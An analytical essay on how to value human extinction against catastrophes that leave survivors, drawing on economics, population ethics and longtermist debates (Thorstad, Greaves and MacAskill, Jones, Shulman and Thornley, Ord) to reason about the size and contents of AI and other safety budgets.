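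Surveys and experiments give little support for giving extra weight to deaths in a catastrophe. Economists call one risk more catastrophic than another if both kill the same number of people on average but the first has a wider spread of outcomes. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives is more catastrophic than the certain loss of 10. Hammitt describes a review by Rheinberger and Treich of 19 studies that asked people to choose between such risks. People almost always preferred the more catastrophic one. They may have liked the good chance that nobody would die, or thought it fairer for everyone to share the same fate. On this evidence, a government that followed public preferences would give less weight to deaths in a catastrophe than to other deaths, though choices about accidents may be a poor guide to how people would weigh the deaths of billions.

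People pay more to avoid risks that they dread or cannot control. In one British study, they valued preventing a death on an underground railway 1.5 times as much as preventing one on the roads. The difference was associated with passengers' lack of control, but the number who might die together did not explain it. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, people's answers in Taiwan implied a value of a statistical life of $3 million to $12 million, 1.5 to 6 times as high as earlier estimates there for fatal lung disease. Hammitt asks whether such answers reflect considered judgement or panic.

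People also dislike a risk slightly more when its size is uncertain. In a 1991 experiment, people faced a risk of nerve disease that was either 110 or 240 in a million, an average of 175. They disliked it as much as a known risk of 191 in a million, about 9 per cent above that average. However, the economist Nicolas Treich has shown that dislike of uncertainty need not make people pay more for protection when they are also unsure whether the protection works, as is the case with most AI safety measures.

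Some safety regulators have still applied a premium. A long-standing Dutch guideline for chemical plants and similar sites allowed accidents that kill 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. An accident that killed ten times as many people had to be a hundred times rarer, which amounts to a tenfold premium on each death. Extended to 5 billion deaths, the guideline would allow one such event in about 10²² years, and no government could show that it met that standard for AI or anything else. Such rules show that a premium is politically possible, but they give no usable number for a global catastrophe.

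### Extinction risk and impatience

Everything so far treats the discount rate as fixed. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who come to believe in a risk of extinction will discount the future more heavily, and so become less willing to pay for anything that benefits them later, including protection against extinction.

In their model, humanity dies out each year with probability *M*. If it survives, each person still dies with probability *m*. Selfish people value next year only if they will be alive to enjoy it, so they multiply its value by the chance that both they and humanity survive. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves still values the years after their own death, because their children will enjoy them. In a dynasty of constant size, births replace deaths, so *m* drops out of the calculation. *M* remains because extinction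 would end the dynasty. The table assumes that *m* is 2 per cent.

| | Yearly discount factor | Weight on a benefit in 50 years, *M* = 0.1% | Weight on a benefit in 50 years, *M* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) | 35% | 22% |
| Dynasty of constant size | 1 − *M* | 95% | 61% |

Raising *M* from 0.1 to 1 per cent cuts the value of the distant benefit by about 36 per cent in both cases. Raising *m* would affect only the selfish person. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this impatience helps to explain why governments neglect extinction risks, but they do not test this against behavioural data.

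Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk of extinction. They mention a pause in the development of dangerous AI capabilities and certain kinds of safety research as possible examples. People can approve such a measure and lower their estimate of *M* at the same time, which makes them more patient again. This exception is large because it covers every AI safety measure that anyone would want to fund for its effect on extinction. The paradox therefore better explains why frightened people might neglect pensions, railways or basic science than why they might neglect AI safety.

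Even for effective measures, though, a higher risk has two opposing effects. There is more danger to remove, but if the danger continues every year, the future that people protect is shorter. Suppose a measure halves this year's extinction risk but not later years' risk, and *M* and *m* are the only reasons to discount. For the dynasty, the measure is worth half a year of life whether *M* is 0.1 or 1 per cent, because the two effects cancel out. For the selfish person, it is worth about 9 days at the lower risk and 61 days at the higher one. Ordinary mortality already limits that person's future, so a tenfold rise in extinction risk shortens it by much less than a factor of ten.

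If the danger from AI comes only once, as Jones assumes, the dynasty also values removing a given fraction of the danger in proportion to how large the danger is. Impatience is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for people who expect a high risk of extinction to last for centuries and who care about the descendants they might lose.

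## What the death of the last survivors adds under different moral views

A ministry that cares only about people now alive has no reason to treat the last death differently from the first. Many people think the last death is worse because it also ends humanity, but their views on how much worse differ by a factor of trillions.

Suppose, for illustration, that advisers report three risks for the coming decade: a 3 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent of humanity, a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent, and a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everyone. In the table, *F* is the value of the future that extinction would prevent, as a multiple of the value of everyone alive today. Each loss is a percentage of the value of everyone alive today.

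| Catastrophe | Expected loss, *F* = 0 | Expected loss, *F* = 1 | Expected loss, *F* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of losing 10% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% chance of losing 60% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% chance of losing everyone | 0.5% | 1.0% | 500.5% |
| Total | 1.4% | 1.9% | 501.4% |
| Extinction's share of the total | 36% | 53% | 99.8% |

When *F* is zero, nearly two-thirds of the expected loss comes from catastrophes that leave survivors. When *F* is 0.8, extinction accounts for half of the loss. At 1,000, extinction outweighs everything else so heavily that an analyst could leave out the other two rows without changing any decision.

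Few people could name their own *F*, but we can infer it from their choices. Someone who is indifferent between losing a fifth of humanity for certain and a 1 in 10 chance of extinction has an *F* of 1. Someone who would sacrifice half of humanity to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction has an *F* of about 500.

### Counting the people who would have lived

On a strict person-affecting view, *F* is zero. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for longtermism describes people who hold this view as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". Narveson (1983), a philosopher in this tradition, denied that anyone has a duty to promote the survival of the species.

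Many people who hold such views also accept the Asymmetry, the view that we ought to avoid creating miserable lives but have no duty to create happy ones. *F* may then be negative. If 1 per cent of future people would have lives not worth living, their suffering counts against survival, and the happiness of the other 99 per cent does not count in its favour. So a ministry can use the person-affecting view to set *F* at zero only if it also leaves out future misery.

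The total view adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, so it produces the largest numbers. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) sets out an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom before criticising it. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives, compared with about 80 if only people alive today are counted.

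Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species. Their main estimate, which they consider conservative, is 10²⁴. It rests on small probabilities of futures with enormous populations, in which humanity settles other planets or conscious digital minds exist.

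Greaves and MacAskill's AI example shows how much *F* matters. They assume that $1 billion of careful spending would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction by 0.001 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending saves an expected 80,000 living people at $12,500 each, about three times what they say it costs to save a life with bed nets. Including 10¹⁴ future lives lowers the cost to about $1 per life. On these figures, bed nets are more cost-effective if a donor counts only living people, but AI safety is thousands of times more cost-effective if the donor also counts future people.

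Most people probably fall between these two donors and care about their descendants, but less about more distant ones. To put a number on this in a simple model, suppose the population stays constant, everyone lives to 80, and there are equal numbers of people of every age. People alive today then have 40 years left on average, and everyone born later has a full 80 years, discounted by how far in the future they live.

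| Yearly discount rate | *F* | Extinction's share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.2 | 40% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 47% |
| 2% | 1.0 | 53% |
| 1% | 2.2 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 25 | 93% |

The discount rates that governments use therefore give an *F* of about 1 or less. A person who gives full weight to the next two generations and none to later ones has an *F* of about 2. Such people have good reason to give extinction extra weight, but no good reason to ignore a catastrophe that kills 60 per cent of people.

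Two other views make the quality of future lives more important than their number. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. Suppose a life barely worth living scores 0, a typical life today scores 10, and the threshold is 4. A future life at 10 then adds 6 to the world's value, while one at 3 subtracts 1, even though the person living it is glad to be alive. If 12,500 more generations lived at 3, *F* would be about −1,250 and extinction would look like a great improvement.

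Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, gives this result and the "sadistic" conclusions of critical-level views as reasons to reject them. For example, if the threshold is 4, adding one person who suffers at −5 lowers total value by 9, while adding ten people at 3 lowers it by 10, so creating the one who suffers is better on this view.

An average view ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If their wellbeing averaged 5 and future people's averages 7, another 100 billion people would raise the overall average to 6. A hundred times as many, 10 trillion, would raise it only to 6.98, so a longer future soon adds very little. If future lives are on average exactly as good as past ones, their absence doesn't change the average.

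### Reasons that do not depend on a head count

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the main difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. Several philosophers have tried to explain why that matters without adding up future happiness.

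In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) starts with people now alive. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects few people to be indifferent. Cancer researchers, for instance, would have less reason to continue, because a cure may take decades and would help people only briefly.

In the doomsday example, humanity ends and everyone the reader loves and leaves behind dies early. Scheffler separates these two losses with a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile, so no more children are born but nobody dies early. He finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread, and that even music, food and learning might lose some of their appeal. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value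 of many of their activities.

If he is right, the end of humanity can harm people without shortening anyone's life. Suppose universal infertility took away a quarter of the value of each person's remaining life. For the living, that would be as bad as a catastrophe that killed a quarter of them, even though it would cause no early deaths.

This is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone within days, because nobody would be left to live without successors and there would be no despair to add to the deaths. Scheffler still holds that events after our deaths can matter to us even though we never experience them, and on that view sudden extinction also defeats much of what the dead had worked for. He even says that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. But he is comparing a world without successors with ordinary mortality,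 which people accept, not with everyone dying young. His argument therefore implies that *F* is positive but does not show that it exceeds 1.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts maximising the number of happy lives with responding properly to humanity's "final value", the value it has for its own sake. Great works of art, cultures and natural wonders also have final value, and someone who appreciates it will want them to survive. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the word, suggests that people think of humanity more as something like a corporate body, independent of its members, than as all living humans. If so, a catastrophe that killed 60 per cent of people would damage that body, but only extinction would destroy it.

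Other arguments concern what we owe to people in the past. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that extinction would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. Toby Ord makes a related argument in *The Precipice*, drawing on Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. He argues that humanity has handed down its life and culture over some 10,000 generations, and that a generation that let this end would fail everyone before it. Ord is willing to call people moved by this argument longtermists, although they need not estimate how many people will live in the future.

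Fanciullo objects that none of these philosophers says how much extra value survival has. He imagines a long future in which every life is barely worth living, then makes the lives barely not worth living, one at a time. Survival is better than extinction at the start and, he assumes, worse by the end. If the verdict changes as soon as total wellbeing falls below zero, the extra value of survival is less than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If it changes later, someone has to say where, and any point looks arbitrary. Calling survival and extinction "imprecisely equal" over part of the range still requires saying where that part ends.

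This objection is too strong as a refutation, because most values are hard to quantify. Nobody can say exactly how many lives would have to be saved to justify demolishing a cathedral, but the cathedral is still valuable. It is still a correct warning to policymakers, because Scheffler, Frick and Ord each say that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, but none gives a figure to put in a budget. The total view gives a figure, but only after someone has forecast the whole human future.

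Some decisions don't require an exact value for *F*. For example, a ministry that would change its plans only if *F* were above 5 just has to judge whether humanity's survival is worth more than five times the lives of everyone now alive. Many people could answer that without a moral theory.

### How long humanity would last anyway

The larger values of *F* also face factual objections. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson thinks these are the more promising way to resist longtermism, because rejecting it on moral grounds alone creates severe theoretical problems.

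Thorstad argues that Bostrom's calculation understates the size of the task. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. For the chance of that to reach even a millionth of a percentage point, extinction risk must stay below about two in a million in every century. Ord puts this century's existential risk at one in six. People today might lower the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have little influence over the rest.

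If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, later dangers also limit humanity's expected future to about four more centuries. The next table applies Thorstad's revised estimates of future lives, and two from Greaves and MacAskill, to the three risks at the start of this section.

| Assumption about the future | Future lives | *F* | Extinction's share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ | 125 trillion | almost 100% |
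| Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate | 10¹⁴ | 12,500 | 99.99% |
| 10 billion people a century, 0.1% risk a century | 10¹³ | 1,250 | 99.9% |
| 10 billion people a century, 1% risk a century | 10¹² | 125 | 99% |
| 10 billion people a century, 20% risk a century | 40 billion | 5 | 77% |
| 1.66 births per woman, no risk of extinction | 20–30 billion | 2.5 to 4 | about 70% |

The last row comes from the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears. Fertility is below replacement in most rich countries, and if the world average settles at 1.66 births per woman, the population will keep shrinking and few more people will ever be born. Even at 1.8 births, only about 30 billion more people will be born. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a reversal weak. Fertility is also falling in the groups with the most children, children do not reliably copy their parents' family size, and labour-saving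 goods such as washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline.

These corrections change practical conclusions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated, by one method, that spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1 per cent would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes and counts only the reduction in this century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. An American agency might still pay that, but the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

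Longtermists can reply that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and doubts it, but the reply works even if the hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will drop to 1 in 10,000 a century after this one. Humanity would then last another 10,000 centuries on average, with 10 billion people in each. That possibility alone adds about 125 to *F*, far more than the 5 from a constant 20 per cent risk. Nobody can confidently rule out a 1 per cent chance of a safer future, so *F* on the total view is probably at least in the hundreds. The same reasoning weakens the fertility forecast, which would have to hold for many centuries.

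### Whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether people's influence on the future fades faster than the future grows. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Reducing existential risk, he assumes, would raise the chance that civilisation exists in a thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. He gets that very pessimistic figure by supposing that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour.

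If civilisation stays on Earth, he values it at 6 billion QALYs a year. The benefit of having saved it lasts until some later event makes the rescue irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such an event has a yearly probability *r*, the benefit lasts 1/*r* years on average, and the two options are equal when:

**2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ *r* = 10,000, so *r* ≈ 1.2 in 100 million**

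This condition is demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves might exceed the threshold by itself. If humanity instead spreads through the galaxy, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and the threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000 a year. It also rises if the money is more effective. If $1 million buys a 1 in 10 billion improvement, and a civilisation on Earth and nearby is worth a hundred times today's, reducing existential risk is the better use of money so long as *r* is below about 0.6 per cent a year.

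Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if people simply maximise expected value, because even a tiny chance of a stable, spacefaring civilisation has enormous expected value. But he is uneasy that, on some reasonable assumptions, nearly all of longtermism's advantage comes from a chain of possibilities with a joint probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people suspect that expected value is a bad guide when probabilities are that small.

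This objection has least force against extinction. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the expected effects of some decisions fade with time, so that the near future matters most. They deny that this is true of spending on extinction risk, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again after dying out. Extinction persists without any upkeep, unlike a constitutional reform, which can lapse within a decade. The uncertainty is mostly about how long humanity would last if it survived, so the argument depends again on Thorstad's table. A ministry that refuses to act on probabilities of 10⁻¹⁸ can drop space settlement from its estimate of *F* and still get a value well above 1.

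### Whether the future would be good

These large numbers all depend on future lives being worth living on balance. The Global Priorities Institute acknowledges that if they are not, early extinction might be the lesser evil. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* defends the hopeful view, and finds that nearly all the expected value, or disvalue, lies in futures where humanity or its successors colonise space. That makes the question harder, because nobody knows much about what such lives would be like.

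Doubt about the sign of *F* can reduce it more than doubt about its size can. If the future is equally likely to be worth plus or minus 1,000 present generations, *F* is zero. If the chance that it is good is 60 per cent, *F* is 200. At 55 per cent, *F* is only 100, and no evidence about the next million years could support choosing one of these probabilities over the other.

One reply is that survivors can try to improve a bad future, while nobody can reverse extinction. This is persuasive for asteroids and pandemics but less so for AI. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses superintelligent AI to crush all opposition and then hands power to a system with the same goals. People would survive but could not correct the bad outcome, which might last as long as civilisation did.

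AI also weakens the link between human extinction and the loss of the future. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that kills everyone might settle other planets with a vast population of digital minds, and Greaves and MacAskill think that such minds could matter morally as much as people do. For someone who agrees, how bad extinction by AI would be depends on how well those minds would live. *F* could be close to zero if they flourished, though that would do nothing for the 8 billion people killed. Frick's view may imply a different conclusion, since flourishing digital minds would not obviously preserve the humanity he values.

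### When survivors do not recover

The table of three risks assigns all of *F* to extinction and none to the other two catastrophes. That is right only if survivors eventually rebuild everything. Greaves and MacAskill worry about an engineered pandemic that leaves too few people alive for the species to recover. Survivors might also remain in a permanently poorer or smaller civilisation, or die in a later disaster that a larger population could have withstood.

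Even moderate losses can matter if the population stays small. Drawing on Alexandrie and Eden, whose models sometimes leave survivors with no economic reason to have more children, Thorstad suggests that wars and famines in the coming decades could affect the number of future lives to within a factor of 10 to 100 of what extinction would do. At the extreme, a catastrophe that kills 60 per cent of people also removes 60 per cent of everyone who would have lived later. With *F* at 1,000, the expected losses then become:

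| Catastrophe | Survivors recover fully | 10% chance of no recovery | Survivors never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of losing 10% | 0.3% | 30% | 300% |
| 1% chance of losing 60% | 0.6% | 61% | 601% |
| 0.5% chance of losing everyone | 500.5% | 500.5% | 500.5% |
| Extinction's share of the total | 99.8% | 85% | 36% |

In the last column, extinction's share is again 36 per cent, as it is for a ministry that cares only about the living. Any positive *F* would give the same share, because every catastrophe now destroys the same fraction of the future as of the present.

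Humanity seems likely to recover eventually from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of its people. Whether it would recover from one that kills 60 per cent depends on what happens to crops, machinery, knowledge and political order. This larger catastrophe is twice as likely as immediate extinction, so if it had even a 50 per cent chance of leading to extinction later, it would reduce the expected value of the future by as much. If its 3.2 billion survivors never recovered, it would be the worst of the three dangers. Longtermists therefore cannot rank these dangers by the probability of immediate extinction alone.

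## How the distinction changes the size and contents of a safety budget

For a ministry that puts *F* at 1,000, extinction is about a thousand times as bad as it is for a ministry that counts only people now alive. But its safety budget cannot be a thousand times as large, because the money comes out of the same national income and each extra dollar removes less risk than the last. The contents of the budget can change more than its size, since some measures that are nearly worthless to one ministry are among the best purchases for the other.

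### One more generation in Jones's model

In one run, Jones modelled mild concern for the future by adding a single future generation, equal in number to the people now alive. He valued each of its lives at twice the value of an average American's remaining life. This triples the value at stake but raises the best level of safety spending only from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

Even that rise is slightly too large. Jones reduces the value of living people's remaining lives to allow for the ten years before the danger arrives, but his result fits his equation only if he did not do the same for the future generation. Leaving out that reduction makes the value at stake about 3.7 times the original. Exactly tripling the value gives about 27 per cent.

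Spending rises by less than the stakes because of diminishing returns. When the stakes triple, more spending is worthwhile until an extra dollar removes only a third as much risk as before. Since spending a year's GDP halves the remaining removable risk, reaching that point would take about 1.6 more years of GDP, or 16 percentage points a year for a decade. With an exact tripling, the rise is only about 12 points, because people who have already given up a fifth of their income feel each further cut more.

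In Jones's 10 million simulations, adding the generation raises average spending from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent of GDP. The share of runs in which people should spend nothing falls from 33.1 to 15.0 per cent, and the share in which they should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP rises from 65.1 to 84.2 per cent.

All these budgets contain the unit error described earlier, so the baseline figures are correct for an initial risk of 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. The table uses the corrected equation for both risks and adds a ministry with *F* at 1,000. It keeps Jones's assumption that spending can remove at most half of the risk.

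| | Only people now alive | One future generation added | *F* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk 10%: best share of GDP | 15.8% | 29.5% | 77% |
| Risk that remains | 6.7% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Initial risk 1%: best share of GDP | 0 | 5% | 60% |
| Risk that remains | 1% | 0.86% | 0.51% |

If the initial risk is 10 per cent, the spending justified by self-interest alone achieves two-thirds of the risk reduction that money can buy. If it is 1 per cent, self-interest justifies no reduction, while slight concern for the next generation justifies spending 5 per cent of GDP. The amount that concern for future generations adds to the budget therefore depends heavily on the risk AI poses to people alive today.

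### A budget that voters would reject

No government could take 60 or 77 per cent of national income for a decade to make AI safer. Shulman and Thornley use this kind of result to argue against what they call a strong longtermist policy, which treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They say the argument for it "overshoots", because it supports more spending to prevent catastrophes but also sacrifices that hardly anyone would accept.

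At $14.2 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $4.8 quadrillion, so lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $4.8 billion to a ministry that counts only those lives. If the ministry multiplied that value by an *F* of 1,000, it would pay $4.8 trillion, or more than 15 per cent of a year's GDP, for a reduction too small for anyone to detect.

Shulman and Thornley describe what a government with a strongly longtermist policy might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It could build colonies in remote places or deep underground, cut the residents off permanently and train them to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation would also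 deprive living people of new medicines. They conclude that longtermists should not ask for such a policy.

### How close ordinary policy comes

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government that funded every measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. One reason they give is that the measures that reduce existential risk most, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save living people cheaply enough to pass the test. The other is that once a government has funded those measures, the remaining ones have less risk left to remove.

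They illustrate the second reason with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The resulting existential risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes existential. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever is added second removes only 0.25.

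The second measure loses half its effect in this example because the first has already removed half the risk. Shulman and Thornley's real package would remove far less. By their figures, it would cut a total risk of 1.85 per cent by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. At least 73 per cent of the risk would remain, so later measures would keep at least 73 per cent of their effect. A government that funded everything worth its cost would go beyond the package, but later measures would lose most of their effect only once most of the risk was gone.

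The claim therefore rests mainly on the first reason, that measures which fail the test do much less to reduce existential risk. Shulman and Thornley draw a graph to show this, but they say each measure's position on it is provisional. Their evidence about spending is firmer. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and they estimate that worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk was under $100 million a year when they wrote. Such small sums suggest that the next few billion dollars would do a lot of good, but we can't infer from them how much good the last few billion in a longtermist budget would do.

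Even with steeply diminishing returns, the two policies can remove quite different amounts of risk. Suppose each tenfold increase in AI safety spending removes the same amount of risk, and ordinary analysis justifies $10 billion a year, two tenfold increases from the $100 million. A longtermist ministry with *F* at 9 has ten times as much at stake and should spend $100 billion, which is three increases, so the ordinary budget achieves two-thirds of the longtermist reduction. With *F* at 999, the longtermist ministry would want five increases, and the ordinary budget would achieve two-fifths of the reduction. The two budgets remove nearly the same amount of risk only if there is a limit to how much risk spending can remove and the ordinary budget already comes close to it.

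Jones's curve has such a limit, but whether ordinary spending gets near it depends on how effective the spending is. In his baseline, the selfish budget removes 67 per cent of the removable risk. When he assumes that spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of that risk instead of half, the selfish budget removes 15 per cent, while a ministry with *F* at 1,000 would remove 87 per cent.

Cooperation between countries could close much of the gap without appealing to the future. If every country joined a coalition that valued all lives at the American rate, the coalition would have about 24 times as much at stake as the United States alone. An American ministry would need an *F* of 23 to get the same increase. Poorer countries use lower values per life, so the true multiple is smaller. Shulman and Thornley are right that a coalition could pay for measures too expensive for any one member.

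### Ord's objections

When Shulman and Thornley posted their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, Toby Ord replied that he sympathised with the case based on people alive today, though he doubted that it quite succeeded. He agreed that policies have to be politically feasible, but denied that longtermism asks too much of the present generation. He argued that most people think lives matter equally wherever someone is born, yet don't conclude that a government may demand vast sacrifices for foreigners. Longtermists can likewise value future people equally and still limit what the present generation must give up.

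Ord pointed to his advice in *The Precipice*, where he wrote that the world spends less than 0.001 per cent of its income on existential risks. He suggested raising that at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, with perhaps 1 per cent as a longer-term target. He thought this close to the $400 billion package, which he put at 2 per cent of a year's American GDP. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion covers ten years. The package costs about 0.13 per cent of GDP a year, so Ord's 1 per cent target is nearly eight times as high.

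Thornley also narrowed the claim about overshooting to the best-known longtermist argument, which adds up the happy lives that extinction would prevent. Other longtermist arguments may not overshoot, but a government can't use them to decide how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. Ord's own target of one per cent supports this reply. It is moderate, but a comparison with spending on ice cream can't show that it is better than half or twice as much.

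Ord's criticism of the cost-benefit case is harder to answer. He noted that Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and assigns a much lower value to each life, and estimated that the package would fail a British cost-benefit test by a factor of about 25. On the cautious assumptions used earlier, the benefit to Britain would be about $58 billion, or about a seventh of the package's cost. That cost includes monitoring American sewage, which Britain would have no reason to pay for. Still, few countries could justify such a package alone, and Ord warned that international agreements are hard to reach even when everyone would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone as a hopeful precedent, because cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone and would gain more if others joined.

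Ord added that a package that only just passes on average probably contains parts that fail, and that a government should drop those parts. Thornley replied that each part would probably pass under less cautious assumptions. Ord's objection has less force for AI, because the $10 billion programme passes on its own if it removes even a very small part of the risk.

Ord and Thornley also disagreed about democracy. Ord objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable" because voters elect leaders partly to exercise moral judgement, as some leaders did in ending slavery. Thornley answered that anyone may argue for future generations, but he opposes a policy whose cost exceeds what people are willing to pay by both a large factor and a large amount. Their positions are therefore close in practice, although Ord doubted that anybody had seriously proposed such an extreme policy.

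### Measures that move up or down the list

Measures that make a catastrophe less likely to begin, such as research on controlling AI systems and better laboratory safety, reduce both expected deaths and the probability of extinction. They therefore rank high whether the priority is preventing mass death or preventing extinction. A refuge ranks high only if the priority is preventing extinction, because it improves humanity's long-term prospects but does little for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley call such things *pure longtermist goods*.

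Suppose a refuge for 10,000 people costs $10 billion and has a 1 in 10 chance of working, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this decade of a catastrophe that would kill everyone outside it. The refuge would save one life on average, worth $14.2 million, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test by a factor of about 700. But it would also lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000. If *F* is 1, that is worth about $480 billion to an American ministry, 48 times the cost. An *F* of just over 0.02 is enough to justify building it.

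A ministry doesn't need to be strongly longtermist to want a refuge, but it has to give the future some value and believe the refuge would work. That belief is more plausible for a pandemic than for a hostile AI that controls the surface and has centuries to find the survivors.

Some stores and shelters would also protect many people alive today. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects fewer deaths, but still billions. Food reserves large enough to carry whole populations through failed harvests would save many of these people, so both ministries would want such reserves. Only the ministry that values the future would want a vault of seeds and technical manuals for a few thousand survivors. A refuge is also ordinary civil defence on an island whose whole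 population could survive by closing its borders.

Nuclear war drops furthest in priority when a ministry switches from counting deaths to counting existential risk. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the existential risk from it at 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for AI. If a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe would each kill five-ninths of humanity, AI causes twice as many expected deaths as nuclear war but a hundred times the existential risk. A treaty that removes 1 per cent of the nuclear danger therefore prevents half as many expected deaths as a programme that removes 1 per cent of the AI danger, but a strict longtermist would value it about a hundredth as much.

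That hundredth is too low because, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge, a nuclear war could leave the survivors less able to withstand a later disaster. They still expect a longtermist government with a fixed budget to move money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemic measures that fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. They think the move would hardly affect existential risk, since the best AI and pandemic measures would already be funded. But many people could die if it displaced good nuclear measures.

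Some researchers would go further and put extinction ahead of everything else. One of the people behind the idea of "gradual disempowerment", writing in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argues that other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out. That is true of a disaster with no survivors, but in the earlier illustration with three catastrophes, the two that left survivors caused nearly two-thirds of the loss to living people, and resilience can save lives in both.

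### Five dollars a year

If its citizens want refuges, a government can fund them without adopting a theory about future people. Shulman and Thornley propose adding *altruistic willingness to pay* to the calculation, which is what people would pay for the sake of others or a moral commitment. If Americans would give an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on pure longtermist goods, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for extensive refuges.

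The principle comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when a policy violates their moral commitments, and that cost-benefit analysis should count this loss. American agencies have occasionally counted it. The Department of Justice once supported a rule on access to buildings partly by pointing out that people who don't use wheelchairs would pay something to secure access for those who do, and that a few pennies each would be enough to justify the rule.

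One standard objection is that people who care about strangers care about the costs those strangers bear as well as the benefits they receive, so counting only the benefits exaggerates the case. Shulman and Thornley reply that this does not apply to refuges, because future generations will not pay for them. Another objection is that charities can act on people's moral commitments. But many people will contribute only if they know others will too, and a tax can guarantee that.

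The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result. A survey might not settle the figure either, because people's answers barely respond to the size of a risk, and many would perhaps offer $5 for a refuge whatever it achieved. The sum also implies very modest concern for the future. It comes to $16.5 billion over ten years, and if that reduced extinction risk by 1 in 10,000, Americans would be acting as if *F* were about 0.03. An *F* of that size would justify the refuge in the example, but it would add only 3 per cent to the value of preventing an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.

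### If some people would always survive

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who presented the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, concluded that it would be very hard. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the study found that extinction was still possible. It called for stronger safety work and risk planning but did not support shutting down AI research.

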